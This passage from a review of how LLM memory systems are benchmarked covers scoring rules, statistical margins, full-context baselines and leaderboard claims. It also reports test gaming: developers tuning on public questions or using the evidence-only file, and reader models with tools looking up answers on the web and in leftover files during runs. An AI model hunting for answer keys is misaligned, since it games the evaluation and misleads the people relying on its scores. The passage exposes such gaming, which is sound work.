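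The same experiment measured the effect of two sentences that are in Chanhnourack's original prompt for knowledge updates but not in Wu and colleagues' prompt. In every repetition, the judge accepted 70 of 72 answers with Wu and colleagues' prompt and 69 with Chanhnourack's.

Some researchers average several judgements of each run. *Mem++* (2026), which describes a memory system for organisations, reports the mean of three. Averaging reduces the variation from the judge but not from the reader, which may answer differently each time. Chanhnourack's second full run of the same Opus set-up scored 475.

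### Scoring the search

Recall@k is the share of the labelled evidence found among the first $k$ items that a memory system retrieves. For the question about how many doctors the user visited, Chanhnourack's system ranked the three evidence sessions 13th, 15th and 16th, so Recall@10 is 0 and Recall@16 is 1.

Another common measure, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also takes the order into account. An evidence item at position $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 at the top of the list and 0.25 at position 15. The program adds up these values and divides by the sum for a perfect ordering:

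$$\frac{0.263+0.250+0.245}{1+0.631+0.5}\approx0.36.$$

The doctors question therefore has a perfect Recall@16 but an nDCG@16 of only 0.36. The reader still counted the doctors correctly, so a low nDCG doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

Finding more evidence does not always improve the answers. In *EvalMem* (2026), a study of seven memory systems, fetching more items always increased the chance of including the evidence. But on LoCoMo, answer accuracy peaked at eight to ten items and then fell, because the additional items were increasingly distractors.

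Retrieval scores become ambiguous when a system stores notes as well as the original messages. On 2 April, the invented user asks how to post a lamp abroad and mentions that Ana has just moved to Valencia. Suppose a memory system writes three notes about that message:

- Ana lives in Valencia.
- Ana has moved.
- The user wants to post a lamp abroad.

The answer key labels the original message as evidence. If the search returns only one of the notes, the scorer has to decide whether that counts as finding the evidence.

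*Same Ranking, Different Winner* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) compares three scoring rules. Raw credit accepts only the original message, source credit also accepts anything the system made from that message, and canonical credit accepts only the notes. Under raw credit, the note that gives Ana's city earns nothing. Under source or canonical credit, the note about the lamp earns as much as the note about the city.

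They saved the top 60 results of four search programs on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, then scored the same lists under each rule. Switching from raw to canonical credit changed nDCG for 83.4% to 94.0% of the questions, depending on the program and benchmark. This covers only questions whose evidence the system had turned into at least one note. The two rules credit different items, so many small changes would be unsurprising, but about two thirds of the scores moved by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

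The choice of rule can also decide which system wins. Panthi and Abdelfattah report these nDCG scores for two existing memory systems:

| Benchmark | Credit rule | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Raw | 0.275 | 0.434 |
| LoCoMo | Source | 0.663 | 0.579 |
| LoCoMo | Canonical | 0.617 | 0.409 |
| LongMemEval-S | Raw | 0.567 | 0.231 |
| LongMemEval-S | Source | 0.717 | 0.812 |
| LongMemEval-S | Canonical | 0.435 | 0.730 |

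MemoryOS leads on LoCoMo with raw credit and trails with the other two rules. On LongMemEval-S it is the other way round.

To check whether the looser rules are fair, Panthi and Abdelfattah examined all 1,902 cases from the four search programs in which both looser rules gave credit but raw credit was zero. Five language models judged whether the credited note supported the answer. In an earlier trial on 115 cases, four of the five had mostly agreed with a human annotator. By majority vote, the note fully supported the answer in 29.2% of cases, partly supported it in 39.6% and didn't support it in 31.2%.

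The 29.2% applies only to these disputed credits, and some of the partly supporting notes may be useful. For example, a question about three doctors needs several notes, none of which is enough by itself. The result still shows that a note made from the right message often lacks the right fact.

Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend choosing the scoring rule according to what the reader receives. If it receives notes, canonical credit should be the main score, with raw credit reported beside it as a stricter minimum. If it receives original messages, raw credit should be the main score. None of the 11 papers they checked specified which stored form earned credit.

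### Margins of error

If a system answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin is widest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%:

| Questions | Accuracy | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | ±40 |
| 30 | 50% | ±18 |
| 500 | 50% | ±4.4 |
| 500 | 95% | ±1.9 |

Pakhomov and colleagues criticise LongMemEval for having only 30 preference questions and as few as six questions in some multi-session subgroups. On 30 questions, a system that scores 50% and one that scores 60% differ by three answers, which could easily be due to chance. ConvoMem, their own benchmark, has more than 10,000 questions in most categories, so its margins of error there are below one percentage point.

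The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, so it accounts only for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Adding questions doesn't reduce errors from a lenient judge or make wrong answer keys less common.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is a poor assumption for LoCoMo because all 1,540 non-adversarial questions come from ten conversations. If a system handles one pair of speakers badly, many of the roughly 154 questions about them suffer together. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect:

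$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a conversation. Even a correlation of 0.02, chosen here for illustration, gives a design effect of about 4. The 1,540 questions then carry as much information as about 380 independent ones, and the margin at 50% accuracy grows from ±2.5 to ±5.0 points.

Another way to allow for this is to resample whole conversations. For his LoCoMo intervals, Chanhnourack drew ten conversations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result, 10,000 times over. Ten conversations is still a small sample. Yu and colleagues tested on only two of the ten and note that their results aren't comparable with published scores on the full benchmarks. LongMemEval largely avoids the problem because every question has its own history.

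### Comparing two systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, a paired test is more informative than a separate margin of error for each system. It uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. The McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

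Chanhnourack compared his full output, question by question, with a simpler selection of sessions on LongMemEval-S. GPT-6.1 Sol read both, and answered 474 of the 500 questions correctly with the full output and 454 with the simpler one. It got 23 questions right only with the full output and three only with the simpler one. If the two were equally good, so uneven a split would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the separate 95% intervals, 92.5% to 96.4% and 87.9% to 93.0%, overlap slightly. The estimated gain is 4.0 percentage points, with an interval from 2.2 to 6.0.

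The same test found no clear difference between two of his readers, Claude Opus and Grok 4.6, which scored 479 and 476 in their first runs. Opus alone was right on 13 questions and Grok alone on 10. Tossing a coin for each of those 23 questions would give a split at least this uneven about two thirds of the time.

When two systems differ on 23 questions, the split must be at least 17 to 6 for a result that uneven to arise by chance less than 5% of the time. That is a lead of 11 questions, or 2.2 points on LongMemEval. A smaller lead can be enough if the systems differ on fewer questions, but it must be at least six, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

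### What a one-question lead means

Chanhnourack's best run answered 479 of 500 questions correctly, one more than the 478 published for Chronos, a rival system. That lead of 0.2 points disappeared when the same answers were judged again, and a second run of his system fell three questions behind Chronos. The 95% intervals are 93.7% to 97.2% for his system and 93.4% to 97.1% for Chronos. He found no question-by-question results for Chronos, so nobody can run the paired test. He doesn't claim first place, and these results wouldn't support that claim.

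He tried eight readers and reported the highest score as his main result. If several systems are equally good, the highest score among them will usually be partly due to luck, and a margin of error calculated for a single run doesn't account for this.

Some differences on leaderboards come only from how scores are averaged. Mastra's memory system reports 94.87% on LongMemEval, but its own counts add up to 468 correct answers out of 500, or 93.6%. The higher figure is the average of the scores for each question type, so the 30 preference questions count as much as the 133 multi-session ones. Another system, OMEGA, averages the same way and reports 95.4%, although its 466 correct answers make 93.2%. OMEGA therefore ranks half a point ahead of Mastra by published percentage, despite having two fewer correct answers.

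### What a score has to state

Penfield Labs proposes a minimum list for comparing memory systems: how the system takes in the history, the embedding model (which turns text into vectors for searching), the answering prompt, the judge model and its prompt, the number of runs, and the standard deviation of their scores. The reader model belongs on the list too, because it can change a score more than most of the other settings.

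When *EvalMem* gave all seven memory systems the same embedding model, accuracy changed by 1.2 to 6.8 points for the systems whose original model was replaced. A table that compares systems with different embedding models can therefore credit a memory design with an improvement that comes from the embedding model used for search.

A reported score should also come with the dataset version and the exact questions used. *Mem++* lists its LongMemEval results on the 470 answerable questions next to published baselines that cover all 500. Leaving out the abstention questions would raise Chanhnourack's best run from 95.8% to 96.2%, a gain twice the size of a one-question lead. On LoCoMo, *Mem++* uses 1,520 questions, while *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) uses 1,540.

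For judged answers, a report should give the judge's exact model version, the date, and whether the judge reads the whole reply or only the final answer. For word overlap, it should state how the program cleans up the text before counting. For retrieval scores, it should give the value of $k$ and the rule for crediting notes, and compare scores only on questions that every rule can score. For an average, it should give the number of correct answers as well as the percentage.

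The most useful thing to publish alongside a score is the reply and verdict for each question. Other researchers can then run paired tests, apply a stricter judge or leave out questions with faulty keys without repeating the experiment. Published files can also reveal differences in test setup that a percentage doesn't show. For example, the agentmemory project claims 481 correct answers on LongMemEval, more than Chronos or Chanhnourack's system, but its code and run log show that it used the evidence-only file instead of the full LongMemEval-S histories.

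## Does a high score show that a system has a good memory?

A high score shows that a memory system and its reader together answered most of the questions, but not how much the memory system contributed. With a strong reader, ordinary search over the old chats scores above 90% on LongMemEval, and on LoCoMo a model that read each conversation in full beat a well-known memory product. Developers have also raised scores in ways that wouldn't help a user.

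### From 60% to 95% in two years

LongMemEval's first results suggested that assistants had no working memory. GPT-4o lost 26 points when it read the full history instead of just the evidence sessions, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 41, falling from 74.4% to 33.4%. Products with a memory feature did badly on much shorter histories. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues put 97 of the questions to ChatGPT and Coze after only three to six sessions of chat:

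| What answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole history as text | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o-mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze with GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |

GPT-4o could answer nearly all the questions when it was given the text, so the two products must have lost most of their points in storing or retrieving the facts. ChatGPT, for example, tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on. The test separates memory from reading ability unusually well because the histories were short enough to read easily.

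Scores on the standard test then rose quickly. Sen, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, describe one of the systems near the top and list several earlier ones. Together with Chanhnourack's results, their list gives this sequence for LongMemEval-S:

| Published | System | Reader | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | None (whole history in the window) | GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| January 2025 | Zep | GPT-4o | 71.2% |
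| June 2025 | EmergenceMem | GPT-4o | 86.0% |
| December 2025 | Honcho | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% |
| February 2026 | Mastra | GPT-5-mini | 93.6% |
| March 2026 | Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% |
| September 2026 | Archivist, better of two runs | Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% |

From December 2025 on, every row has a new reader and a new memory system, so the table can't show which caused the rise. ContextStream, another vendor, has since reported 96.8% with Claude Opus 5.5.

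Mem0 is a memory system that has a model extract facts from each conversation. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Mem0's LongMemEval score rose from about 49% to 93.4% when the company released a new algorithm in April 2026. The company now gives its score as 94.4%. According to ContextStream's comparison, Mem0 doesn't say which model answered the questions or which model graded the answers for that figure. Without this information, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the algorithm.

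LoCoMo's scores have also risen. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists 41.4% for the best search-based system in 2024 and 87.9% for people, both measured by word overlap. It then lists 68.44% for Mem0 in 2025 and 91.6% for a later version, both scored by an LLM judge, so part of the rise comes from the change in scoring. Mem0's latest figure is 92.5%. Because of errors in the answer key, a perfect system would score only about 93.6%, which leaves LoCoMo almost no room to separate good systems.

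### Short prompts and full prompts

*Context Rot* tested whether long histories still made 2025 models perform worse. Hong and colleagues took the LongMemEval-S questions that involve updates, dates or several sessions, and discarded 38 that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. They asked the models each of the remaining 306 questions twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens).

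The model families from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all did markedly better on the short prompts. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised scores on both short and long prompts, but the gap remained.

The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. One question asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The history contains both dates, and the answer is six, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give them. An LLM judge marks this reply as wrong, the same as a made-up number, although a user would probably prefer "I can't find the dates" to the wrong interval. The full-prompt scores therefore depend both on how well a model finds information and on how readily it guesses.

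Newer models show the same pattern on another benchmark. In *MemOps* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.916 when the evidence was next to the question and 0.790 when it was buried in a long conversation. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.848 to 0.663.

How well a model copes with the full LongMemEval history depends greatly on the model. The four smaller open models in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) scored between 19.2% and 38.0%. Emergence AI's *State of the Art Results in Agentic Memory* puts o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at roughly 76% to 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.20%. A memory system's score means most beside the full-context score of the same reader. *ZenBrain* (2026), *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) and *Chronos* allow that comparison:

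| Reader | Whole history | With a memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 47.7% (ZenBrain) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | 65.6% (StateMem) |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 92.6% (Chronos) |

The last row shows that a memory system can improve a model's answers as well as save tokens. Chronos picks out dated events and converts phrases such as "last month" into calendar dates. With Chronos, GPT-4o correctly answered many questions that it had got wrong from the full text.

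Sen and colleagues' comparison of systems with stronger readers doesn't include scores for those readers when given the full history. Their best result, 95.6%, used Claude Opus 4.6. Judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, Opus 4.6 might have scored nearly as high by reading everything.

### When the whole history fits in the window

If a model can read the entire history each time someone asks a question, it doesn't have to remember anything, and the benchmark tests how well it reads a long text, much like a needle-in-a-haystack test. Honcho, which sells a memory system, calls recall tests that fit in frontier models' context windows "no longer particularly meaningful" in a post announcing its own high scores.

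Some of the strongest evidence comes from a dispute between two vendors. *Mem0* (2025) compared the company's system on LoCoMo with several rivals and with a model that read each conversation whole. Mem0's best version scored about 68%, and the rival system Zep scored 65.99%. In Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, a reply posted in May 2025, the company objected that Mem0 had set up its product wrongly:

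- Mem0 gave both speakers the role of the user, so Zep's software probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing.
- It added the dates to the message text instead of using the field that Zep provides for them.
- It ran Zep's searches one after another instead of at the same time, which made Zep look slower.

With its own set-up, Zep measured 75.14%. This figure was itself a correction, because the first version of the post had miscalculated the score.

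Zep also pointed out that, in Mem0's paper, a model that read the whole conversation without a memory system scored about 73%. This weakens the case for both companies' products, because the score was about five points higher than that of Mem0's best version and within about two points of Zep's own figure for its product.

Zep criticized LoCoMo's conversations as too short, at 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, and recommended LongMemEval, whose 115,000-token histories nearly filled GPT-4o's context window. That recommendation is weaker now that some models have million-token windows.

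Simple search also does well on LoCoMo. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a test in which basic file operations reached 74%, and conclude that the benchmark fails to separate trivial methods from intelligent ones. Chen and Paracha's plain search over the raw chat text scored almost the same, 74.61%. *Back to Basics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores the conversation unchanged and ranks each session by the one message closest to the question. Its top three sessions contained 69.39% of the evidence on LoCoMo, compared with 56.85% for the best of the other systems tested, several of which build elaborate summaries or graphs.

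Chanhnourack's first version searched by meaning and gave the sessions it found straight to a reader model, which answered 452 of 499 LongMemEval questions correctly (90.6%). Months of published engineering by several companies have added about five points to the score this simple method gets with a recent reader.

ConvoMem, Pakhomov and colleagues' own benchmark, produced the widest gap. On its harder material, with histories of up to 150 conversations, they report scores of 70% to 82% for a model that reads the full history and 30% to 45% for Mem0. On plain facts about the user, the full-history model started at 94.7% and Mem0 at 77.5%. The gap grew with the number of facts a question needed. At 300 conversations, the full-history model correctly answered about 83% of the questions that draw on six messages, compared with 25% for Mem0.

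ConvoMem favours using the full history because its checks removed any question that a small model couldn't answer from the evidence. Pakhomov and colleagues also tested a version of Mem0 that predates its 2026 algorithm.

More recent comparisons are mixed. On *OmniMemBench* (2026), which includes images and sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.750 with the full history, and a simple search system scored 0.594. The full history helped most with summaries (0.642 against 0.205) and with facts that had changed (0.607 against 0.310), since both draw on many sessions. Simple search scored higher on looking up a single fact (0.980 against 0.816). Two weaker models that read the full history scored below simple search overall. On *MINTEval* (2026), though, even a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored above 80% on single facts with the full history, far ahead of the search and memory systems.

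### What reading everything costs

The main reply to this argument is that running an assistant this way for long would be too expensive. In Pakhomov and colleagues' tests, answering one question from a history of 300 conversations cost 8 or 9 cents using the full text. Mem0 cost around a tenth of a cent however long the history was. At 50 messages a day, using the full text would cost more than $4 a day for one user, compared with a few cents for Mem0.

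Reading everything also becomes slow as the history grows. The full-context method took one to two seconds to respond at first and 23 seconds at 300 conversations, while Mem0 took three to seven seconds throughout. Mem0 became faster after 10 to 20 conversations.

Accuracy also fell, from 82% to about 65% at 300 conversations. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend the full history for a user's first 30 conversations and find it workable up to about 150. They estimate that an hour of chat a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, close to the length of a LongMemEval-S history, so the benchmark would represent a user's first month.

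For longer histories they tried a compromise, in which a model extracts the relevant parts of each block of ten conversations and a second call answers from the extracts. At 300 conversations, this scored higher than using the full history on questions about implicit connections that needed one piece of evidence (70.8% against 63.5%), but lower on those that needed two (57.7% against 65.5%).

Given these costs, a score on a short history can also reflect how good a system's memory is. A system that answers from 1,000 tokens has had to store and find the right facts, even if a bigger model could have read the whole history. ZenBrain gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 963 tokens per question instead of 105,669, and the score fell by 4.5 points. Its 47.7% is a respectable result for a memory system, although it looks poor in a ranking.

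Supermemory, another vendor, publishes a comparison that lists token counts beside scores. It gives 71.2% at 1,600 tokens for Zep, 90.4% at about 12,000 for Honcho, and 64.0% at 115,000 for GPT-4o reading the whole history with the note-taking prompt. The scores alone would not show that Honcho's reader had more than seven times as much text as Zep's.

A system cannot read the whole history when a test is longer than any model's context window. The scores near 95% are for LongMemEval-S, while LongMemEval-M's 1.5 million tokens exceed most models' windows. Mem0 reports that its score falls from 94.4% on LongMemEval to 64.1% on BEAM at one million tokens and 48.6% at ten million, though BEAM's questions also change with length. Supermemory says LongMemEval-V2 has histories of up to 25 million tokens and reports scoring 84.0 on it with about 20,000 tokens per question.

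### How much the reader contributes

Chanhnourack's system saves the text it has chosen for each question, up to 16 sessions, so he could give identical text to different readers. Their scores out of 500 were:

| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 479 |
| Grok 4.6 | 476 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 93 |

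The saved text included every labelled evidence session for 491 of the 500 questions, so hardly any of these errors can come from a failed search. Scores for the same "memory" ranged from 19% to 96%.

The readers also differed in their software, the tools they could use and the extra instructions they received, so the spread doesn't come only from the models. Nemotron, which has 30 billion parameters, got only about 27% right even on the quarter of questions with the least text. Either the model couldn't handle the task or something went wrong in the way it was run. Without Nemotron, the range is still 43 questions, many times the gap between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard.

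Better readers also make the design of the memory matter less. Sen and colleagues removed parts of Chronos one at a time and retested it on 116 questions. Removing its index of dated events, which they present as the core of the system, cut accuracy with GPT-4o from 93.1% to 58.6%. With Opus 4.6, the model they used to set their record, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.2%, a loss of three questions, which could easily be chance.

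Mastra's memory system scored higher when only the reader model changed. *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) reports 84.23% with GPT-4o and 94.87% with GPT-5-mini. Counted by question, the scores are 84.8% and 93.6%, so the new reader added almost nine points.

Barnes adds that Mastra's GPT-4o score beats an evidence-only run. A system that has to search can do this because an evidence-only score also depends on the prompt. Wu and colleagues report two evidence-only scores for GPT-4o, 87.0% and 92.4%, and both are higher than Mastra's.

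Search still affects some answers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 20 more questions correctly from Chanhnourack's full output than from the simpler selection of the ten sessions closest in meaning to the question. Nearly all the difference came from the 34 questions for which the ten sessions lacked some of the evidence. It answered 11 of these correctly from the ten sessions and 29 from the full output. For the other 466 questions, about nine in ten, the ten sessions held all the evidence, and it answered 443 correctly from them and 445 from the full output.

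### Finding a session is not answering the question

MemPalace, a free memory program launched in April 2026, gained more than 47,000 stars on GitHub in two weeks, helped by a claimed score of 96.6% on LongMemEval. It stores conversations word for word and sorts them into "wings" and "rooms", based on the old technique of memorising things by placing them in an imagined building.

The 96.6% was a Recall@5 score in its most generous form, which counts a question as a success if at least one of the first five results comes from an evidence session. Dey and Viradecha put the share of questions MemPalace answered correctly at about 67.2%. The palace structure contributed little to the search score. A standard database with default settings reaches 96.6% on the same text, and using the rooms to steer the search lowered the score to 89.4%.

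Counting a single hit as success flatters a system most when a question needs several sessions. Suppose a search finds each of $m$ evidence sessions with probability $r$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-r)^m,\qquad P(\text{all})=r^m.$$

With $r=0.8$ and two sessions, the search finds at least one of them 96% of the time and both only 64% of the time.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from LongMemEval. The question asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. In one session the user mentions ordering it on 5 February, and in another that it arrived on 10 February. A search returned the order and other chats about photography but missed the arrival. Under the generous rule this is a hit, but no reader could work out from it that the answer is five days. Over the whole benchmark, the paper's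 own system found at least one message containing evidence for 91.4% of the questions and answered 82.2% correctly.

ContextStream reports all three numbers for its run. At least one evidence session reached the reader for all 500 questions, all of the evidence sessions did for 491, and the reader answered 96.8% correctly. The first figure looks the most impressive but is the least informative.

Recall and answer accuracy are easy to confuse. MemPalace's maintainers withdrew a table that compared their system's recall with other systems' answer accuracy. Dey and Viradecha mention this, but their own table makes the same mistake by listing Mastra's 94.9%, an answer accuracy score, under Recall@5. The table also gives about 99% for Supermemory. According to Nunchi AI, a competitor, Supermemory later described that claim as a parody of how companies report memory benchmarks.

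MemPalace's second claim was 100% on LoCoMo, which it reached by fetching 50 items per question, practically the whole conversation. With ten items, it scored 60.3%, or 88.9% when a language model re-sorted the results. Fetching more items raises recall for any system, however poor, because even a system that returns $k$ of $n$ sessions at random finds a given session with probability $k/n$. Chanhnourack's system fetches 16 sessions, about a third of a typical LongMemEval-S history, so its high recall should be compared with the roughly one-third that random selection would achieve. High recall is much harder to reach with only five sessions.

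### Tuning on the public questions

Wu and colleagues released all 500 LongMemEval questions with their answers, so a developer can study the failures, change the system and run the same test again. MemPalace's maintainers did this to reach a claimed 100% recall. They gained the last 0.6%, or three questions, by examining specific wrong answers, which they later described as teaching to the test. They replaced the claim with 98.4% recall, measured on 450 questions after tuning on the other 50.

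Few developers report a separate set like this. Chanhnourack states that he developed every component of his system on the same 500 questions. In one step he compared five ways of ordering the extra sessions, and the best gave the reader complete evidence for 462 of the 470 answerable questions, against 454 for the second best. Choosing the best method on the test questions makes the result slightly better than it would be on new ones, and the effect grows over dozens of such choices.

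He also recorded rejecting a checking step in which a model had to cite evidence or revise its answer. The step corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers but made 11 of 58 right answers wrong. A developer who tested it only on the failed questions would have seen an improvement.

ContextStream scored 96.8% on LongMemEval overall and 96.0% on a held-out half of the questions. If the halves are the same size, it scored 97.6% on the other half, and a gap of four questions is small enough to be chance. But both halves come from the same list of topics, the same prompts and the same few annotators. A system could fit patterns in LongMemEval, such as evidence that follows "By the way", and still do well on the half it hadn't seen. Questions from a different benchmark are a stricter check. Yu and colleagues' small model, for example, gained far less on LoCoMo than on LongMemEval.

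### Answers that leak

The simplest shortcut to a high score is to run the benchmark on the file that contains only the evidence, as the agentmemory project did. Such results also appear in other projects' comparisons. ContextStream, for example, treats agentmemory's 96.2% as on par with its own score, although it notes the easier file in the same row of its comparison.

Readers with tools can look for the answers, as one did on the web in Chanhnourack's runs. Other attempts, which he didn't score, turned up a second public thread and three files from earlier experiments on the same computer that contained the answers. Another reader, Grok 4.6 on its standard setting, tried twice in 2,538 chats to look up an answer on the web, but the software refused one request and the other timed out. These cases are rare, but he found them only by searching the session records he had kept, and leaderboard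 entries seldom come with such records.

Public answers can also end up in a model's training data. LongMemEval has been online since October 2024, so any model trained on later web text may have been trained on some of its questions. None of these results proves that this has happened. A model that had memorised answers would score well even with poor retrieval, and its score would look the same as that of a model that is good at answering from retrieved text.

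### Answering from the question alone

Giving a model the questions without the history would expose memorised answers, because the model would have no other way to know how long an invented user's commute is. In Chen and Paracha's question-only run on LongMemEval-S, the model got almost nothing right except the abstention questions.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini, which came out in July 2024, three months before LongMemEval. The result is therefore good evidence about guessing, but it doesn't show whether newer models have memorised the benchmark. Checking that would require repeating the run with each current reader model, which takes little compute because every prompt is a single question.

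*Back to Basics* includes an experiment on LoCoMo that comes close to a question-only run. Of the three retrieved sessions, GPT-4o-mini received only those without the evidence. Its average F1 was 5.26 out of 100, compared with 21.09 when it received only the right session. The two friends' other conversations were therefore little help. The experiment understates how well a model could guess, though, because a misleading session can lead it to a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given from the question alone.

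Incomplete searches sometimes still lead to correct answers, as 11 of Chanhnourack's did. Some of those questions may need only one of the sessions that the answer key lists, and the reader may have guessed the answers to others. Either way, about a third of the questions with an incomplete search counted as successes for the memory system.

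## Do questions about past facts cover what users need from memory?

Questions about past facts cover only part of what users need. People also expect an assistant to use a remembered fact when they ask about something else, and to stop using it once it is out of date or doesn't belong in the conversation. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test these abilities. Systems score much lower on most of them than on LongMemEval or LoCoMo, partly because of how the builders chose and scored the test items.

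### Requests that don't mention the fact

Suppose a user tells the assistant that she has broken her ankle. If she asks ten days later which ankle she broke, the system can tell from the question what to look for. If she asks for weekend ideas instead, nothing in the request points to the ankle, and a search is more likely to return an old chat about hiking. NoLiMa's needles share almost no words with their questions, but those questions are still requests for the fact in the needle. The LongMemEval items closest to the weekend request are its preference questions, but they name their subject, such as photography.

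In *Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation*, Li, Bantupalli and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this case into ImplexConv, a dataset of 2,500 histories of about 100 sessions each. An item starts with a trait, such as enjoying sports, and an event that rules it out, such as a broken leg. A model proposed 20 events for each trait, and the researchers discarded those too close in meaning to the trait. The model then wrote five more scenarios about the trait, all closer in meaning to the final question than the broken leg is. A search based on the question therefore tends to find chats about sport and miss the injury.

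GPT-4o-mini answered 1.58% of these questions correctly when it read the full history. Its best score, 7.37%, came with the researchers' own search method, which arranges facts in a tree of summaries. o1, a stronger OpenAI model, scored 29.70% with that method and 4.95% with the full history. Poor search can't explain the low full-history scores, because the injury was in the text the models read. Either the models failed to connect it with the question, or the scoring was too strict. An LLM judge compared each reply with one expected answer, and a sensible weekend plan can easily differ from it.

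ImplexConv also has questions where the hidden event supports the trait, and every method scored above 60% on these. They are yes-or-no questions, so much of that score could come from guessing.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, give the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about. They call the early remark the cue and the later one the trigger, and produce such pairs as follows:

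1. Models write two-line dialogues that reveal a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. People keep the ones worth remembering.
2. A model writes five triggers for each cue, set at least a week later, and tries not to reuse the cue's nouns and verbs.
3. Software removes pairs that are too similar in wording or meaning.
4. People confirm that a helpful reply depends on the cue. The pair then goes into one of LoCoMo's long conversations.

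An LLM judge accepts a reply if it acknowledges the cue or adapts to it. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.78 | 26.06 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 62.99 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o with the memory system A-Mem | 59.64 | 17.20 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.24 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o with the best simple search | 45.32 | 15.55 |

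The size of the drop is uncertain, because the LoCoMo column includes that benchmark's wrong reference answers and the two columns use different scoring rules. A bigger problem is that some triggers aren't requests. In one pair, a user feels hollow after the boss yells at them over a mistake, and weeks later reports having redesigned the workflow so that the mistake can't happen again. "Well done, that sounds much safer" is a reasonable reply, but the judge would mark it wrong because it shows no awareness of the earlier remark. The benchmark counts this as equal to ignoring the exam, which does the user more harm.

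### Long answers from many sessions

Users also ask for plans and summaries that draw on months of chats. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests such requests with 1,717 items on study help, personal finance, mental health, fitness and company reports. In one item, a user asks for the full progression of exercises, sets and repetitions since the start of knee rehabilitation. A typical item has a history of about 120,000 tokens, with the evidence spread over three to six sessions, compared with two in LongMemEval-S.

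To check that each question needed its evidence, the researchers had a model answer it three times, first with all the evidence sessions, then with some removed, and finally with about half removed. They kept the question only if two judges agreed that the answer got worse at each step. They also wrote distractors that share words with the evidence but are about something else. For example, when a runner asks how their body coped with longer runs, one distractor describes a robot vehicle's 2.5-hour test "run".

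These items have no short answer, so the reference is what the same model writes from the evidence sessions alone. That answer counts as 10, and two judges score each system's answer against it from 1 to 10. A mean score $s$ becomes a percentage through

$$100\times\frac{s-1}{9},$$

so a 7 is about 67%. Simple search over the original chats scored about 59%, A-Mem 56.0%, EverMemOS 48.4% and Mem0 17.3%. Mem0's extracted facts leave out much of the detail that a training history or a financial plan needs. The selection of questions also counts against it, as Qing and colleagues acknowledge, because their filter favours questions whose answers suffer when detail is missing.

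Finding the evidence often did not lead to a good answer. Among the mental-health items for which simple search found at least 80% of the evidence sessions, 53% of the answers scored 6 or less, which counts as a clear loss to the user under the rubric.

In another experiment, the researchers gave models all the evidence, then added similar sessions as distractors. With 40 added, scores fell from 100% to between 47% and 57%. The first two or so lowered scores by about a quarter. This early drop may overstate the harm, because the 100% is for a light paraphrase of the reference answer. A model given even one extra session writes a new answer, which could differ in emphasis without being worse.

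UTILMEM doesn't test cases like the broken ankle, because its questions name their topics by design. In one request, a finance user lists debts in collection, a disputed hospital charge, a future move, a car and the choice between renting and buying. The system still has to combine information from different sessions, but the user has told it what to look for.

### Facts that go out of date

LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions involve one change to one fact. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark in which people's tastes, plans and documents change over a week, a month or a quarter. A program records what is currently true of each of ten invented professionals and updates the record after every session, and models write the chats from that record. In the quarterly version, an average question depends on 28 sessions and 15 updates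 or deletions.

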